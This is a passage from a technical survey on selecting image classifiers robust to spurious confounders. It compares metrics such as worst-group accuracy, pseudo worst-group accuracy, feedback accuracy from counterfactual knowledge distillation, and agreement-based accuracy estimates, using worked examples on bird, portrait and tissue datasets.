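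The loss isn't always so large. BAM, a 2024 method by Gaotang Li, Jiarui Liu and Wei Hu, trains on the mistakes of a deliberately biased model. One version of it selects the model with the smallest difference between class accuracies. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, this version had a WGA 3.4 points lower than the version with group labels on CelebA, 0.4 points lower on MultiNLI and at most 0.1 points lower on the other two datasets. So selection by class can work even when the smallest group is 2% of its class, perhaps because few of BAM's candidates rely heavily on the shortcut. A weakness of this criterion is that a model that guesses at random also has no difference between class accuracies.

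Ye and colleagues tried three selection metrics for their method, Evidential Alignment: average accuracy, worst-class accuracy and WGA. They don't publish figures comparing the three, but say they used worst-class accuracy when group labels were unavailable. Evidential Alignment estimates how uncertain a model is about each example, then retrains the last layer, weighting misclassified examples by that uncertainty. Its WGA was 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, which retrains the last layer with group labels. Models selected without group labels can evidently perform well, but the two methods also train differently, so one can't attribute the 4-point gap on CelebA to the selection metric.

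Their small experiment with coloured digits shows how much worst-class accuracy can understate a difference between models. The task was to tell 1 from 8, and about 5% of the training images had the colour typical of the other digit. Ordinary training gave a WGA of 3.7%, and Evidential Alignment raised it to 84.6%. If the validation data had the same colour proportions as the training data, the reported group accuracies would give a worst-class accuracy of 94.7% for the first model and 98.6% for the second. This ranks the models correctly but shrinks the difference from 81 points to 4. The ranking is correct only because the correction barely lowered accuracy on aligned images. If it had lowered accuracy on the aligned images of the digit 8 by 5 points, worst-class accuracy would have favoured the uncorrected model.

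### Guessing the groups from a model's errors

If a network learns the confounder first, its early mistakes should mostly be conflicting examples, and a developer can use them to guess the groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build this idea into a tree-shaped network and use the inferred groups for model selection as well. With two classes, they proceed as follows:

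1. Train the network on the class labels for one to three passes through the data.
2. Split the training images of each class into those that the network gets right, called easy, and those that it gets wrong, called hard. This gives four inferred groups.
3. Give the network one output for each inferred group, and train it to predict the group. The output with the highest score also determines the predicted class.
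4. Sort the validation images by their highest-scoring output, and calculate the accuracy in each of the four sets. The lowest is the pseudo worst-group accuracy (pWGA).

Repeating the split gives a deeper tree. Garg and colleagues use pWGA to choose the depth, the checkpoint and the hyperparameters. They stop adding levels when pWGA falls below its previous best by more than a margin for sampling error.

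They also calculate how many of the early errors should be conflicting examples. Let $s$ be the share of aligned examples, and suppose the early network's prediction differs from what the confounder suggests with probability $\epsilon$, whether the example is aligned or conflicting. Then

$$\text{conflicting share of errors}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-s)}{\epsilon s+(1-\epsilon)(1-s)}.$$

With $s=95\%$ and $\epsilon=2\%$, 72% of the "hard" images would be non-aligned. At $s=98\%$, as in the bird photographs, only half would be. In practice the splits were informative, and the hard outputs captured 82% of Waterbirds' landbirds on water, 74% of its waterbirds on land, and 73% of CelebA's blond men.

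pWGA and WGA measure different things. All images in one of the four sets have the same predicted class, so the accuracy of the set is the share of them that really belong to that class. WGA, by contrast, starts from images that share a true class and asks how many the model gets right. The two can be far apart. For trees with two levels on CelebA, pWGA averaged 70.2% on the validation data, and WGA averaged 86.1% on the test data. A developer can therefore use pWGA to rank candidates but shouldn't read it as an estimate of WGA.

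### How close pseudo worst-group accuracy comes to the real thing

Garg and colleagues measured the rank correlation between validation pWGA and test WGA during training. A correlation of 1 means that the checkpoints rank in the same order on both metrics. The table also compares the test WGA of trees whose depth they chose by pWGA and trees of fixed depth. UMNIST is a version of MNIST with very few eights in the training data, and the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

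| Dataset | Rank correlation | Always two levels | Always three levels | Depth chosen by pWGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 86.1% | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| UMNIST | 0.43 | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

On a fifth dataset, of skin lesions, the correlation was 0.71. The paper doesn't report which models would have been selected using true groups, but the results at fixed depths give a lower limit on their WGA. Using true groups to choose the better fixed depth for every run would have given an average WGA of at least 94.4% on UMNIST, so selecting by pWGA lost at least 0.7 points there. On the other three datasets in the table, selecting by pWGA did at least as well as the better fixed depth.

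These correlations probably overstate how useful pWGA is for choosing a model. A developer mostly needs to rank the best candidates, but the correlations cover whole training runs. Both quantities tend to rise as a network improves, so the correlation could be high even if pWGA ranked the last few checkpoints at random. Also, the validation data are not confounded for Colored MNIST, where colour and label are unrelated, or for Waterbirds, where the groups are balanced within each class. The CelebA result is stronger evidence because its validation data are confounded.

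UMNIST is the weak case because the network didn't learn a shortcut. Ordinary training already reached a WGA of 93.9%, so the early network classified many of the rare eights correctly. Garg and colleagues say that their method fails to isolate minority groups whose features are easy to learn, and that severe class imbalance can make this worse.

Label errors could cause a different failure. Suppose 5% of the bird photographs have the wrong label, and an early network predicts purely from the background. Its predictions disagree with the labels on the correctly labelled conflicting photographs, about 1.9% of the total, and on the mislabelled aligned ones, about 4.9%. Only 28% of these hard images are conflicting examples with correct labels. A sound model would score badly on the rest, so selecting by accuracy on these groups would favour a model that reproduces the labelling errors.

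If the candidates are separate networks, the groups inferred from each network's errors differ, so their worst-group accuracies aren't comparable. The developer should infer the groups once, from a single reference model's errors, and score every candidate on those groups. The reference model should rely heavily on the confounder, since a sound model's errors would provide little information about it.

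### Guessing the groups by clustering

Groups can also come from the inputs. GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) trains an ordinary network and clusters its internal features to find subgroups within each class. It then trains with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on the validation data. The method assumes that the confounder is one of the main reasons these features differ between images of the same class.

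Garg and colleagues list published results for GEORGE and for Group DRO with true groups. GEORGE comes close to Group DRO on the digit datasets, with a WGA of 76.4% against 78.5% on Colored MNIST and 95.7% against 96.8% on UMNIST. It is far behind on photographs, with 76.2% against 90.7% on Waterbirds and 53.7% against 89.3% on CelebA. Because GEORGE uses its clusters for both training and selection, these figures don't show whether the clusters worked worse for training or for selection. A likely reason for the gap on CelebA is that portraits of blond people differ not only in gender but also in pose, age, lighting and much else, so a cluster may correspond to any of these.

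### A score based on neuron activations

Zheng and colleagues propose another use of errors, the spuriousness fitness score (SFit). Their method, NeuronTune, takes a trained network, switches off the neurons in its last hidden layer that seem to cause errors, and retrains the output layer. For each neuron $i$ and class $y$, they compare its activations on misclassified and correctly classified examples of that class:

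$$\delta_i^y=\text{median activation when wrong}-\text{median activation when right},\qquad \text{SFit}=\sum_i\sum_y\left|\delta_i^y\right|.$$

A neuron that responds to land should be more active for the waterbirds that the network gets wrong than for those it gets right, so its $\delta$ is positive and NeuronTune switches it off. Zheng and colleagues select the version of the model with the highest SFit. They take a low score as a sign that the model memorises examples, and say that choosing a high score yields robust models in practice. They prove results about $\delta$, but their case for selecting by SFit is empirical.

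NeuronTune had a WGA of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA when models were selected by SFit, compared with 91.8% and 83.0% when they were selected by worst-class accuracy. SFit therefore made almost no difference to NeuronTune's results. The good CelebA result with worst-class accuracy suggests that NeuronTune produces fewer bad candidates than JTT or AFR.

SFit is suited to comparing versions of a model that share the same hidden layers, as NeuronTune's do. Their activations are on the same scale, and the versions differ only in which images they classify correctly. If two networks have different hidden layers, one could score higher only because its activations are larger. SFit is also undefined if the model makes no mistakes in some class, and it depends on very few images if the model makes only two. The errors have to come from held-out data. When Zheng and colleagues looked for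 biased neurons in the training data instead of the validation data, WGA fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA, which they attributed to memorisation.

### Agreement between models on unlabelled data

A developer may have unlabelled photographs from the place where the model will be used. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use such data to predict a model's accuracy there. Two models agree on an example if they make the same prediction, and counting agreements needs no labels. They found that when the accuracies of many networks on original and shifted data lie on a line, as in *Accuracy on the Line*, the agreement rates of pairs of networks also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope $m$ and intercept $b$ on probit axes. The developer can fit $m$ and $b$ to the agreement rates and then calculate

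$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{predicted accuracy})=m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{validation accuracy})+b.$$

This predicts how much accuracy the candidates will lose, but if $m$ is positive, it ranks them exactly as validation accuracy does. A second version also uses the agreement rate of each pair, so it can change the ranking.

Both versions can fail completely if all the candidates use the same shortcut. Suppose each network follows the background except on a random 1% of photographs. Any two of them agree on 98% of the validation photographs, and on 98% of new photographs in which the background is unrelated to the bird. Because the agreement rate is the same on both sets, the fitted line predicts no loss of accuracy, but each network's accuracy falls from 97% on the validation photographs to 50% on the new ones.

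Agreement does reveal a problem when one model is sound and the other is a shortcut model. If the two invented models from the earlier example make independent errors within each group, they agree on 90% of the validation photographs but only 52% of unconfounded ones. That drop shows that at least one model depends on something that changed, but agreement is symmetric, so it doesn't show which one. If nine of ten candidates are shortcut models, the sound one disagrees with all the others and looks like the outlier.

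Someone who can label a few photographs can still use the disagreements. When the two models disagree on an unconfounded photograph, the sound one is right 91% of the time, so labelling ten of these photographs would almost always identify the better model.

### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only one model at a time. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's validation accuracy. The predicted accuracy on the new data is the share of unlabelled examples above the same threshold. The method assumes that when a shift lowers the model's accuracy, it lowers the share of examples above the threshold by the same amount.

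This can work for a model that uses both the bird and the background. The model may be less confident when the two conflict, so a larger share of conflicting photographs lowers the predicted accuracy. But a model that uses only the background is just as confident about a duck on a lawn as about a sparrow on a lawn. ATC would predict about 98% accuracy for the shortcut model on the new photographs, but the model's true accuracy is 52.5%. ATC would predict about 92% for the sound model, so it would rank the two in the wrong order.

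The 2022 paper reports that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, in tests that covered artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of datasets and new subpopulations. A confounder that loses its association with the label is a different kind of change, because the individual features can look the same as before. In the Colored MNIST test data, for example, red and green digits are about as common as in the training data, and only the association between colour and label has changed. A network that predicts from colour alone would stay as confident as before and agree as often with similar networks, while its accuracy fell from about 85% to 10%. Good results on blurred or newly collected photographs are therefore weak evidence that either method can estimate accuracy after a confounder's association with the label changes.

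The paper also proves that, in general, predicting accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best classifier for those data, so every such method depends on assumptions about the shift. Suppose, for example, that in the bird photographs every labelled landbird is on land and every labelled waterbird is on water. The labels then fit two tasks equally well, recognising birds and recognising habitats. A new, unlabelled photograph of a duck on a lawn belongs to the water class in the first task and the land class in the second, and a method can't determine which task the developer meant from any number of such photographs.

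The other substitutes also fail on this collection. A sound model and a shortcut model can both have 100% worst-class accuracy, which leaves no errors from which to infer groups, and no cluster contains conflicting examples. These methods rely on errors, structure in the inputs or new data. If none of these shows which model is sound, the methods can't rank the two, and the developer needs someone who knows what the label should depend on.

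## Feedback accuracy and other metrics based on explanations

Even if every labelled landbird is on land and every labelled waterbird is on water, an ornithologist can tell a sound model from a shortcut model by looking at counterfactuals, which are inputs changed slightly but meaningfully so that the model changes its prediction. A sound model's prediction changes when a sparrow becomes a duck, while a shortcut model's changes when the lawn behind the bird becomes a pond. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) uses an expert's verdicts on counterfactuals to correct a model and to decide which version to keep.

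Their work began with a detector trained on about 1,600 of the rat follicles. Its attribution maps didn't show the expected reliance on cell layers, and they didn't reveal what the detector used instead. Counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the same follicles did reveal it. They turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by making it bigger without adding a layer of cells.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

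Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs a trained classifier, called the student, and a generative model. The generative model converts images into latent codes, which are lists of numbers, and converts codes back into realistic images. One iteration works as follows:

1. Pick an image and a target class other than its label.
2. Adjust the image's latent code in small steps that raise the student's confidence in the target class, until it reaches 80%. Convert the code back into an image, which is the counterfactual.
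3. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has, label the counterfactual with the target class. If it hasn't, keep the original label. Add the counterfactual to the training data.
5. After doing this for many images, retrain the student and calculate its feedback accuracy on the validation data.

After several iterations, the developer keeps the student with the highest feedback accuracy.

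The method uses the generative model because changing pixels directly tends to produce adversarial examples, in which faint noise changes the prediction but a person sees no difference. Changing the latent code instead keeps the image closer to a realistic photograph.

Suppose the student is the shortcut model and the image is a sparrow on a lawn. The counterfactual shows the sparrow on a pond, the teacher still labels it a landbird, and the training data gain a conflicting example with the correct label. The algorithm that Bender and colleagues published in 2025 adds only these rejected counterfactuals to the training data. Delzer and Bender explain that the accepted ones mostly belong to groups that are already large, so adding them would worsen the imbalance.

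The teacher can be a person who clicks one of two buttons for each pair of images. A program can also group counterfactuals with similar changes, so that the person can reject a whole cluster at once. In experiments, the researchers mostly use an oracle, a second network trained on data without the confounder. They note that an oracle makes no sense in practice, because a developer with such data should train the model on those data instead.

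### What feedback accuracy measures

Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals generated from the validation data that the teacher accepts:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{accepted counterfactuals}}{\text{all counterfactuals}}.$$

Suppose a developer generates one counterfactual for each of 200 validation photographs. Before correction, the teacher accepts 30, which gives a feedback accuracy of 15% with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 21%. After some iterations, the teacher accepts 160, or 80%, with an interval from 74% to 85%, which is a clear improvement. But if the teacher had accepted 150 in the previous iteration, the difference between the last two iterations would be 5 points with a standard error of about 4, which is weak grounds for preferring the later model.

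Every validation photograph contributes to this estimate, including the aligned ones, so its standard error is at most 3.5 points with 200 photographs. Average group accuracy (AGA) could have a standard error of 12.5 points with two photographs in each conflicting group. But feedback accuracy estimates how often the teacher agrees with changes that alter the prediction, which need not equal the share of correct predictions on unconfounded data.

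Several counterfactuals from the same image add less precision than the same number from different images. Delzer and Bender generated four per image, so 200 validation images gave 800 counterfactuals. If verdicts on the same image correlate at 0.5, the 800 verdicts give about the same precision as 320 independent ones.

Feedback accuracy still works when the validation data contain no conflicting examples, whereas every metric based only on the validation labels and predictions fails. The generative model supplies the missing examples, such as a sparrow on a pond, and the teacher supplies their true classes. The generative model must therefore be able to produce combinations it never saw in training. It did so on portraits in which a visible copyright tag always went with one hair colour. The counterfactual for a blond person removed the tag and left the hair blond.

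A teacher who makes mistakes compresses the scale. If the teacher gives the wrong verdict at random with probability $e$, and $F$ is the feedback accuracy that a perfect teacher would have produced, then on average

$$\text{measured feedback accuracy}=e+(1-2e)F.$$

With $e=9\%$, the measured values of 15% and 80% would correspond to true values of about 7% and 87%. Random errors don't change the candidates' ranking as long as $e$ is below one half and is the same for every candidate. At $e=50\%$, every model scores about 50%. Systematic errors are worse, because a teacher who relies on the confounder will accept the counterfactuals that should count against the model.

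### The evidence from 2023

The main experiment used 40,000 celebrity portraits, half of them of blond people. Bender and colleagues made three versions, each with a different artificial confounder:

- a copyright tag in the corner with varying opacity
- a change in brightness of up to 24 levels, on a scale from 0 to 255
- a colour shift that added up to 24 levels of red and removed up to 12 levels of green and blue, or the reverse

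They set aside 4,000 portraits as a test set, with all four groups equal in size. From the rest they drew confounded sets of 16,000, varying the share of aligned examples up to 100%. Ordinary classifiers were almost perfect on the confounded training and validation data, but their accuracy on the test set fell as the confounding got stronger, to as little as 50%.

The oracle, trained on the balanced data, was 91% accurate on the test set. CFKD ran for at most five iterations, or twelve when all examples were aligned, and each iteration used counterfactuals for 500 randomly chosen images. CFKD raised test accuracy for all three confounders, bringing it closer to the oracle's.

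The comparison of selection metrics covers only one of these settings, the brightness confounder with 100% aligned examples. As CFKD progressed, feedback accuracy rose with unconfounded test accuracy, while validation accuracy fell. The researchers ran the comparison with an oracle, a human teacher and a human judging clusters, and describe the results as similar.

It is a little surprising that the human did so well here, because the researchers say it isn't obvious what the model changed in their brightness example, before or after correction. A copyright tag would have been an easier case for a human teacher.

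A second comparison used images of colorectal tissue, and the task was to distinguish benign muscle from the connective tissue associated with cancer. The training images were chosen so that the strength of a common stain, haematoxylin, correlated strongly with the cancer-associated class. Feedback accuracy peaked at the same point as accuracy on test images without this correlation, but validation accuracy peaked elsewhere.

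The paper presents all of this evidence as plotted curves. It does not report a correlation coefficient, a confidence interval, or how much test accuracy a developer would lose by relying on the metric.

The curves are also weaker evidence than they look, because each follows a single student through one correction procedure. If CFKD works, test accuracy tends to rise from one iteration to the next, so anything else that rises over the iterations will correlate with it, including the iteration number. The fall in validation accuracy is also expected, because a student that stops using a perfect shortcut has to lose some accuracy on data where the shortcut always works.

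A shared upward trend explains the tissue result less easily, because that experiment tested whether the metric could locate a peak. But two five-point curves would peak at the same point by chance about one time in five. Neither experiment shows whether feedback accuracy can rank models with different architectures, hyperparameters or training methods, which developers usually need to do.

After three iterations with 100 counterfactuals each, the counterfactuals for the follicles removed cell layers instead of just changing the follicle's size. The researchers couldn't check whether accuracy had improved too, because they had no unconfounded follicle data at the time.

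### Results by teacher and by explainer

In 2025, Bender and colleagues again proposed feedback accuracy as the criterion for choosing an iteration, but they reported only the group accuracies of the resulting models and didn't test again whether feedback accuracy tracks them. They tested how much CFKD depends on its teacher and on its explainer, the program that generates the counterfactuals. Feedback accuracy also depends on both.

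The teacher experiment used the coloured squares with a correlation of 0.6 (about 80% aligned examples) and ran for one iteration. The student improved with feedback from an oracle, a human or an automatic check of where the image had changed, and it improved most with the oracle. A teacher that accepted and rejected at random reduced the student to chance level, so the improvement came from the teachers' verdicts and not simply from having more training images.

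The choice of explainer mattered a great deal. The table shows test AGA after correction with four explainers, on data with 98% aligned examples.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

All four use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. ACE did almost as well as SCE on the watermark but achieved nothing on the squares. Bender and colleagues list a bias towards features that occupy few pixels among the weaknesses of the older explainers. That would fit ACE's results, since the watermark occupies a corner of the portrait and the confounder in the squares is the entire background.

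SCE addresses several of these weaknesses. It follows the gradients of a smoother imitation of the classifier, which makes it less likely to get stuck on an adversarial example. It also limits each counterfactual to one feature, and when it makes several for the same image, it blocks the changes it has already used.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured how often explainers avoid adversarial examples. They trained a second network from scratch to imitate the classifier, then counted the counterfactuals that changed both networks' predictions. On the squares, the share was 0% for ACE, 6% for DiME, 6.5% for FastDiME and 36% for SCE. This measure differs from feedback accuracy because the second network is meant to copy the classifier's shortcut too, but it shows how much a score based on counterfactuals can vary with the explainer alone.

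The two papers report different results for FastDiME. On the squares, it closed 76% of the gap between the uncorrected AGA and 100% in the 2025 results, but Bender and Morik report 9%. The two papers' figures for SCE match. Either the settings differed or the results for FastDiME are unstable, and either would be a problem for a selection metric.

Delzer and Bender also used feedback accuracy to choose how many epochs of fine-tuning to keep. (According to the captions of their results tables, model selection was based on validation AGA, with no exception for CFKD.) They didn't compare feedback accuracy with test accuracy. CFKD did well in their study, so selecting this way can produce good models, but any other reasonable stopping rule might have worked as well.

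Their one clear failure was the tissue dataset in which only one class is tied to the confounder. CFKD left AGA unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The counterfactuals looked plausible, and the researchers couldn't work out what was wrong with them. They don't report the selected model's feedback accuracy, so we can't tell whether it was low, correctly indicating that the correction had failed, or high despite the bad model.

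### How a shortcut model could score well

A shortcut model can have a high feedback accuracy in principle, and a small invented example shows how. Let $b$ describe the bird, with 1 for a typical landbird and −1 for a typical waterbird. Let $g$ describe the background, with 1 for land and −1 for water. A model predicts "landbird" whenever

$$0.9\,b+1.0\,g>0.$$

It classifies every typical aligned photograph correctly. On a conflicting one the background always wins, by 0.1, so unconfounded accuracy is 50%.

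A sparrow on land has a score of 1.9. An explainer that changes only the background has to lower $g$ to just below −0.9, which produces a sparrow on a pond, and the teacher rejects it. An explainer that changes only the bird has to lower $b$ to about −1.1, which produces an unmistakable waterbird on land, and the teacher accepts it. Across the validation set, the same model gets a feedback accuracy of 0% with the first explainer and 100% with the second. An explainer that makes the smallest overall change alters both features about equally and stops with a bird halfway between the classes, which the teacher is about as likely to accept as to reject.

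Part of the problem is that the teacher has to say only whether the true class has changed, not whether anything else has. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes explainers that change a person's hair colour and gender at the same time. A teacher would accept such an image as a true change from blond to non-blond, even if the model responded only to gender. A developer can reduce this risk by also asking the teacher whether the image changed in ways that shouldn't matter, and counting those answers separately.

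Feedback accuracy could also rise because the student has become more resistant to adversarial noise. Earlier research summarised in *Counterfactual Training* (2026) found that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when a model is robust to adversarial examples. A teacher should reject a counterfactual that contains only noise, because the true class hasn't changed. CFKD then adds the noisy image to the training data with its original label, which is a form of adversarial training. The next round of counterfactuals may look more realistic, and the teacher may accept more of them, even if the student relies on the background as much as before.

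Using one teacher for both purposes causes two further problems. According to the 2023 paper, the student's decisions become more like the teacher's as CFKD continues, and feedback accuracy approaches 100%. The metric therefore measures agreement with the teacher and cannot reveal any mistake that the student has learned from the teacher. For example, Delzer and Bender found that background colour seemed to be a second confounder in their blond-hair portraits. An oracle trained on data balanced only for gender might also rely on background colour, and would then accept counterfactuals in which only the background had changed. A second teacher that played no part in the training, or a second explainer, would give a more independent score.

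Ordinary misclassifications lower a model's score to some extent, because the published algorithm chooses a target class that differs from the true label. If the student already misclassifies an image as the target class, the explainer has little to change, and the teacher should reject the result. A model that ignores the background but recognises birds poorly would therefore score lower. An implementation that chooses a target class different from the student's prediction would not penalise mistakes in this way.

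Differences in confidence can also affect the scores when a developer compares separately trained models. An overconfident model reaches 80% confidence after a smaller change, so its counterfactuals stay closer to the boundary between the classes and are harder to judge. Two models that use the bird and the background in the same proportions could get different scores for this reason alone.

A developer can test the explainer and the teacher together by planting a confounder, such as a watermark, in the training data. The developer trains one model with the watermark and one without, then checks that the first gets a clearly lower feedback accuracy. If it doesn't, the explainer or the teacher is unsuitable for confounders of that kind. Passing the test with a small watermark is little evidence that they can detect a confounder that covers the whole image.

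### The cost of scoring many candidates

Each candidate needs its own counterfactuals, since they show what changes that model's prediction. Scoring 156 candidates, as in an earlier example, on 200 photographs each would require 31,200 counterfactuals and a verdict on each one. Bender and Morik measured SCE at about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on a high-end graphics processor, so generating them all would take about 18 days.

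Their own explainer, DiDAE, produces about 64 explanations per second and would need eight minutes. It edits the image's representation in a pretrained network along a fixed set of directions, each ideally standing for one feature, and then converts the result into an image. In correcting the squares, it closed 76% to 83% of the gap to perfect accuracy, almost as much as SCE's 89%.

Fixed directions also reduce the teacher's work. With $N$ directions, $M$ models and $K$ counterfactuals per direction, judging every image takes $N\times M\times K$ verdicts, while judging each direction once takes only $N$. For 10 directions, 20 models and 50 counterfactuals, that is 10 verdicts instead of 10,000.

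This makes it feasible to score many candidates, but the confidence intervals above no longer apply. One wrong verdict now affects every counterfactual along that direction for every model. The score for the 10,000 images also depends on only 10 human judgements, so the number of images is a poor guide to its reliability.

### Attribution in irrelevant regions

Another way to use explanations is to measure how much of an attribution map falls where it shouldn't. In explanatory interactive learning, people inspect such maps and mark features that the model should ignore. A related training method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalises the model for high attribution in regions marked as irrelevant. The same idea gives a selection metric, which one could call a wrong-reason score. If $R_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, then

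$$\text{wrong-reason score}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{irrelevant}}|R_i|}{\sum_i|R_i|}.$$

A developer would choose the model with the lowest average score. The benchmark is the score that attribution spread evenly over all pixels would give, rather than zero. If the background covers 80% of a photograph, that score is 80%.

The score requires someone to outline the relevant region in each validation image, but it doesn't require confounder labels or conflicting examples. It suits the bird photographs because the bird and the background occupy different pixels. It can't work if the confounder and the relevant feature share the same pixels, as a follicle's size and its cell layers do. Bender and colleagues point out that even a highlighted copyright tag is ambiguous when opacity is the confounder, because the model may be responding to the tag's faintness or to its solidity.

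The CLEVR-Hans scenes pose the same problem because attribution on the grey cube would count as correct whether the model used the cube's shape or its colour. Simulated user feedback barely improved the image network's unconfounded accuracy on these scenes. This result is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't test the score as a selection metric.

The automatic teacher in the 2025 experiments applies a similar rule to counterfactuals. It computes the absolute difference between the original and the counterfactual, then checks whether more of the change falls inside or outside a mask of the relevant features. This teacher improved the student on the squares, where the foreground square and the background are separate. It would presumably accept a recoloured cube, which a human teacher would reject.

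Bender, Kunz and colleagues cite user studies in which attribution maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the most similar training images did. Automatic quality scores for the maps barely predicted how useful people found them. These studies measured usefulness to people, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a wrong-reason score predicts unconfounded accuracy.

### Sensitivity to a concept direction

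If the confounder is recorded for at least some images, a developer can measure how strongly a model's output responds to it. The method splits the network at one of its layers. Let $a$ be the activations at that layer, $h(a)$ the output that the rest of the network computes from them, and $q$ the confounder label, 0 or 1. Delzer and Bender describe an estimate of the direction in which activations change with the confounder, and the sensitivity of the output to that direction:

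$$v=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)},\qquad S=\nabla_a h(a)\cdot v.$$

$S$ approximates how much the output changes when the activations move one unit along $v$. The images used to estimate $v$ should all belong to one class. Otherwise $v$ also reflects the difference between landbirds and waterbirds, because the background correlates with the label.

To choose a model, a developer could average $|S|$ over the validation images and look for a low value. Several things can make that value misleading:

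- It depends on scale. Doubling all outputs doubles $S$ without changing a single prediction, so separately trained networks aren't directly comparable. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and $v$ avoids this.
- A gradient describes only small changes. If $h$ is the predicted probability, its gradient almost vanishes when the model is very confident. At a probability of 99.9% it is about 250 times smaller than at 50%, for the same underlying score. Using the score before its conversion to a probability removes this particular problem.
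- A model that ignores its input has a sensitivity of zero. The metric can show that a model doesn't use the background, but it can't show that the model recognises birds.

The method also fails when no class contains both confounder values, which is where feedback accuracy is most useful. $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is then zero within each class, so $v$ is undefined. With the usual eight conflicting training images per group, $v$ is defined but may be inaccurate.

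Delzer and Bender's results include some indirect evidence, because RR-ClArC's retraining penalty is based on $S^2$. They don't report whether the corrected models with the lowest sensitivity did best on test data. On the asymmetric tissue images, training with the penalty left AGA almost unchanged. That could mean that lower sensitivity didn't help, that the estimated direction was wrong, or that the selected model's sensitivity hadn't fallen much. A selection metric based on the same direction would also be poorly suited to evaluating RR-ClArC, because RR-ClArC trains the model to do well on it.

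In their 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues change the image instead of using the gradient. They move an image's representation along a direction and convert the result into a new image. They count the direction as used by the classifier only if the new image shows the intended change and the prediction changes. They tested this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public set of 6,144 directions. The direction most active in the photographs, "trains", gave no information about the classifier's decisions. A direction for rail tracks did change predictions, in 40 verified cases. One round of CFKD on that direction raised AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%.

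They used these counts to find confounders in one classifier. The number of predictions that change along a known spurious direction could also be used to choose among several candidates, and it would avoid the problem with small gradients. Someone would still have to look at the images to know what each direction means. For example, the direction automatically labeled "tracks" turned out to represent a central view down a receding track, not the presence of rails anywhere in the picture.

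## Comparing selection metrics and reporting the choice

To test a selection metric, a researcher trains many candidate models, scores each one with the metric on validation data, and compares the scores with accuracy on unconfounded test data. The evidence for feedback accuracy comes from an easier test, in which researchers followed one model through one correction procedure. Rank correlation and regret summarise the results differently, so the better metric by one measure can be the worse metric by the other.

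### Rank correlation and regret

Rank correlation measures how closely the metric's ordering of the candidates matches their true ordering. Suppose there are $n$ candidates without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s rank by the metric and its rank by unconfounded test accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation is then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

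Regret is the difference in true accuracy between the best candidate and the one the metric ranks first. It ignores the rest of the metric's ranking, while rank correlation gives every position equal weight.

The next table shows four invented checkpoints of a bird classifier. The validation set contains 5,000 photographs in the usual proportions, with 50 in each conflicting group. For simplicity, each group's accuracy is the same on validation and test data.

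| Checkpoint | Validation accuracy | WGA | Feedback accuracy | True test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.1% | 4% | 12% | 52% |
| B | 97.5% | 24% | 35% | 62% |
| C | 96.2% | 18% | 81% | 76% |
| D | 92.9% | 86% | 74% | 90% |
| **Selected checkpoint** | A | D | C | |
| **Rank correlation** | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| **Regret** | 38 points | 0 points | 14 points | |

WGA and feedback accuracy have the same rank correlation because each swaps one pair of neighbours. WGA swaps B and C, which doesn't affect the choice because neither is the best checkpoint. Feedback accuracy swaps C and D, so the checkpoint it selects is 14 points worse than the best one. Yet feedback accuracy has a slightly higher Pearson correlation with test accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.87. These numbers are made up, so they don't show which metric is better in practice.

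Regret is easier to interpret next to the regret of a random choice. The four checkpoints average 70%, so picking one at random has an expected regret of 20 points. Selecting by validation accuracy gives much higher regret than that, and selecting by feedback accuracy gives only somewhat lower regret.

Four candidates are far too few to judge a metric, because a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of tests for tools that break a network's activations into interpretable features, points out that with four variants the rank correlation can take only 11 different values. If a metric is unrelated to true accuracy, its rank correlation has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four candidates, 0.20 for 26 and 0.10 for 101. These figures assume separate training runs and are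 probably too low for checkpoints from one run, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

### Metrics that rank well and choose badly

Saito and Yasui (2020), in *Counterfactual Cross-Validation*, compared selection metrics for models that predict how much a treatment helps each individual. "Counterfactual" here means the outcome a person would have had under the other treatment, not an altered image. They used data on 747 children with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. They scored 25 candidate models and repeated the experiment 100 times.

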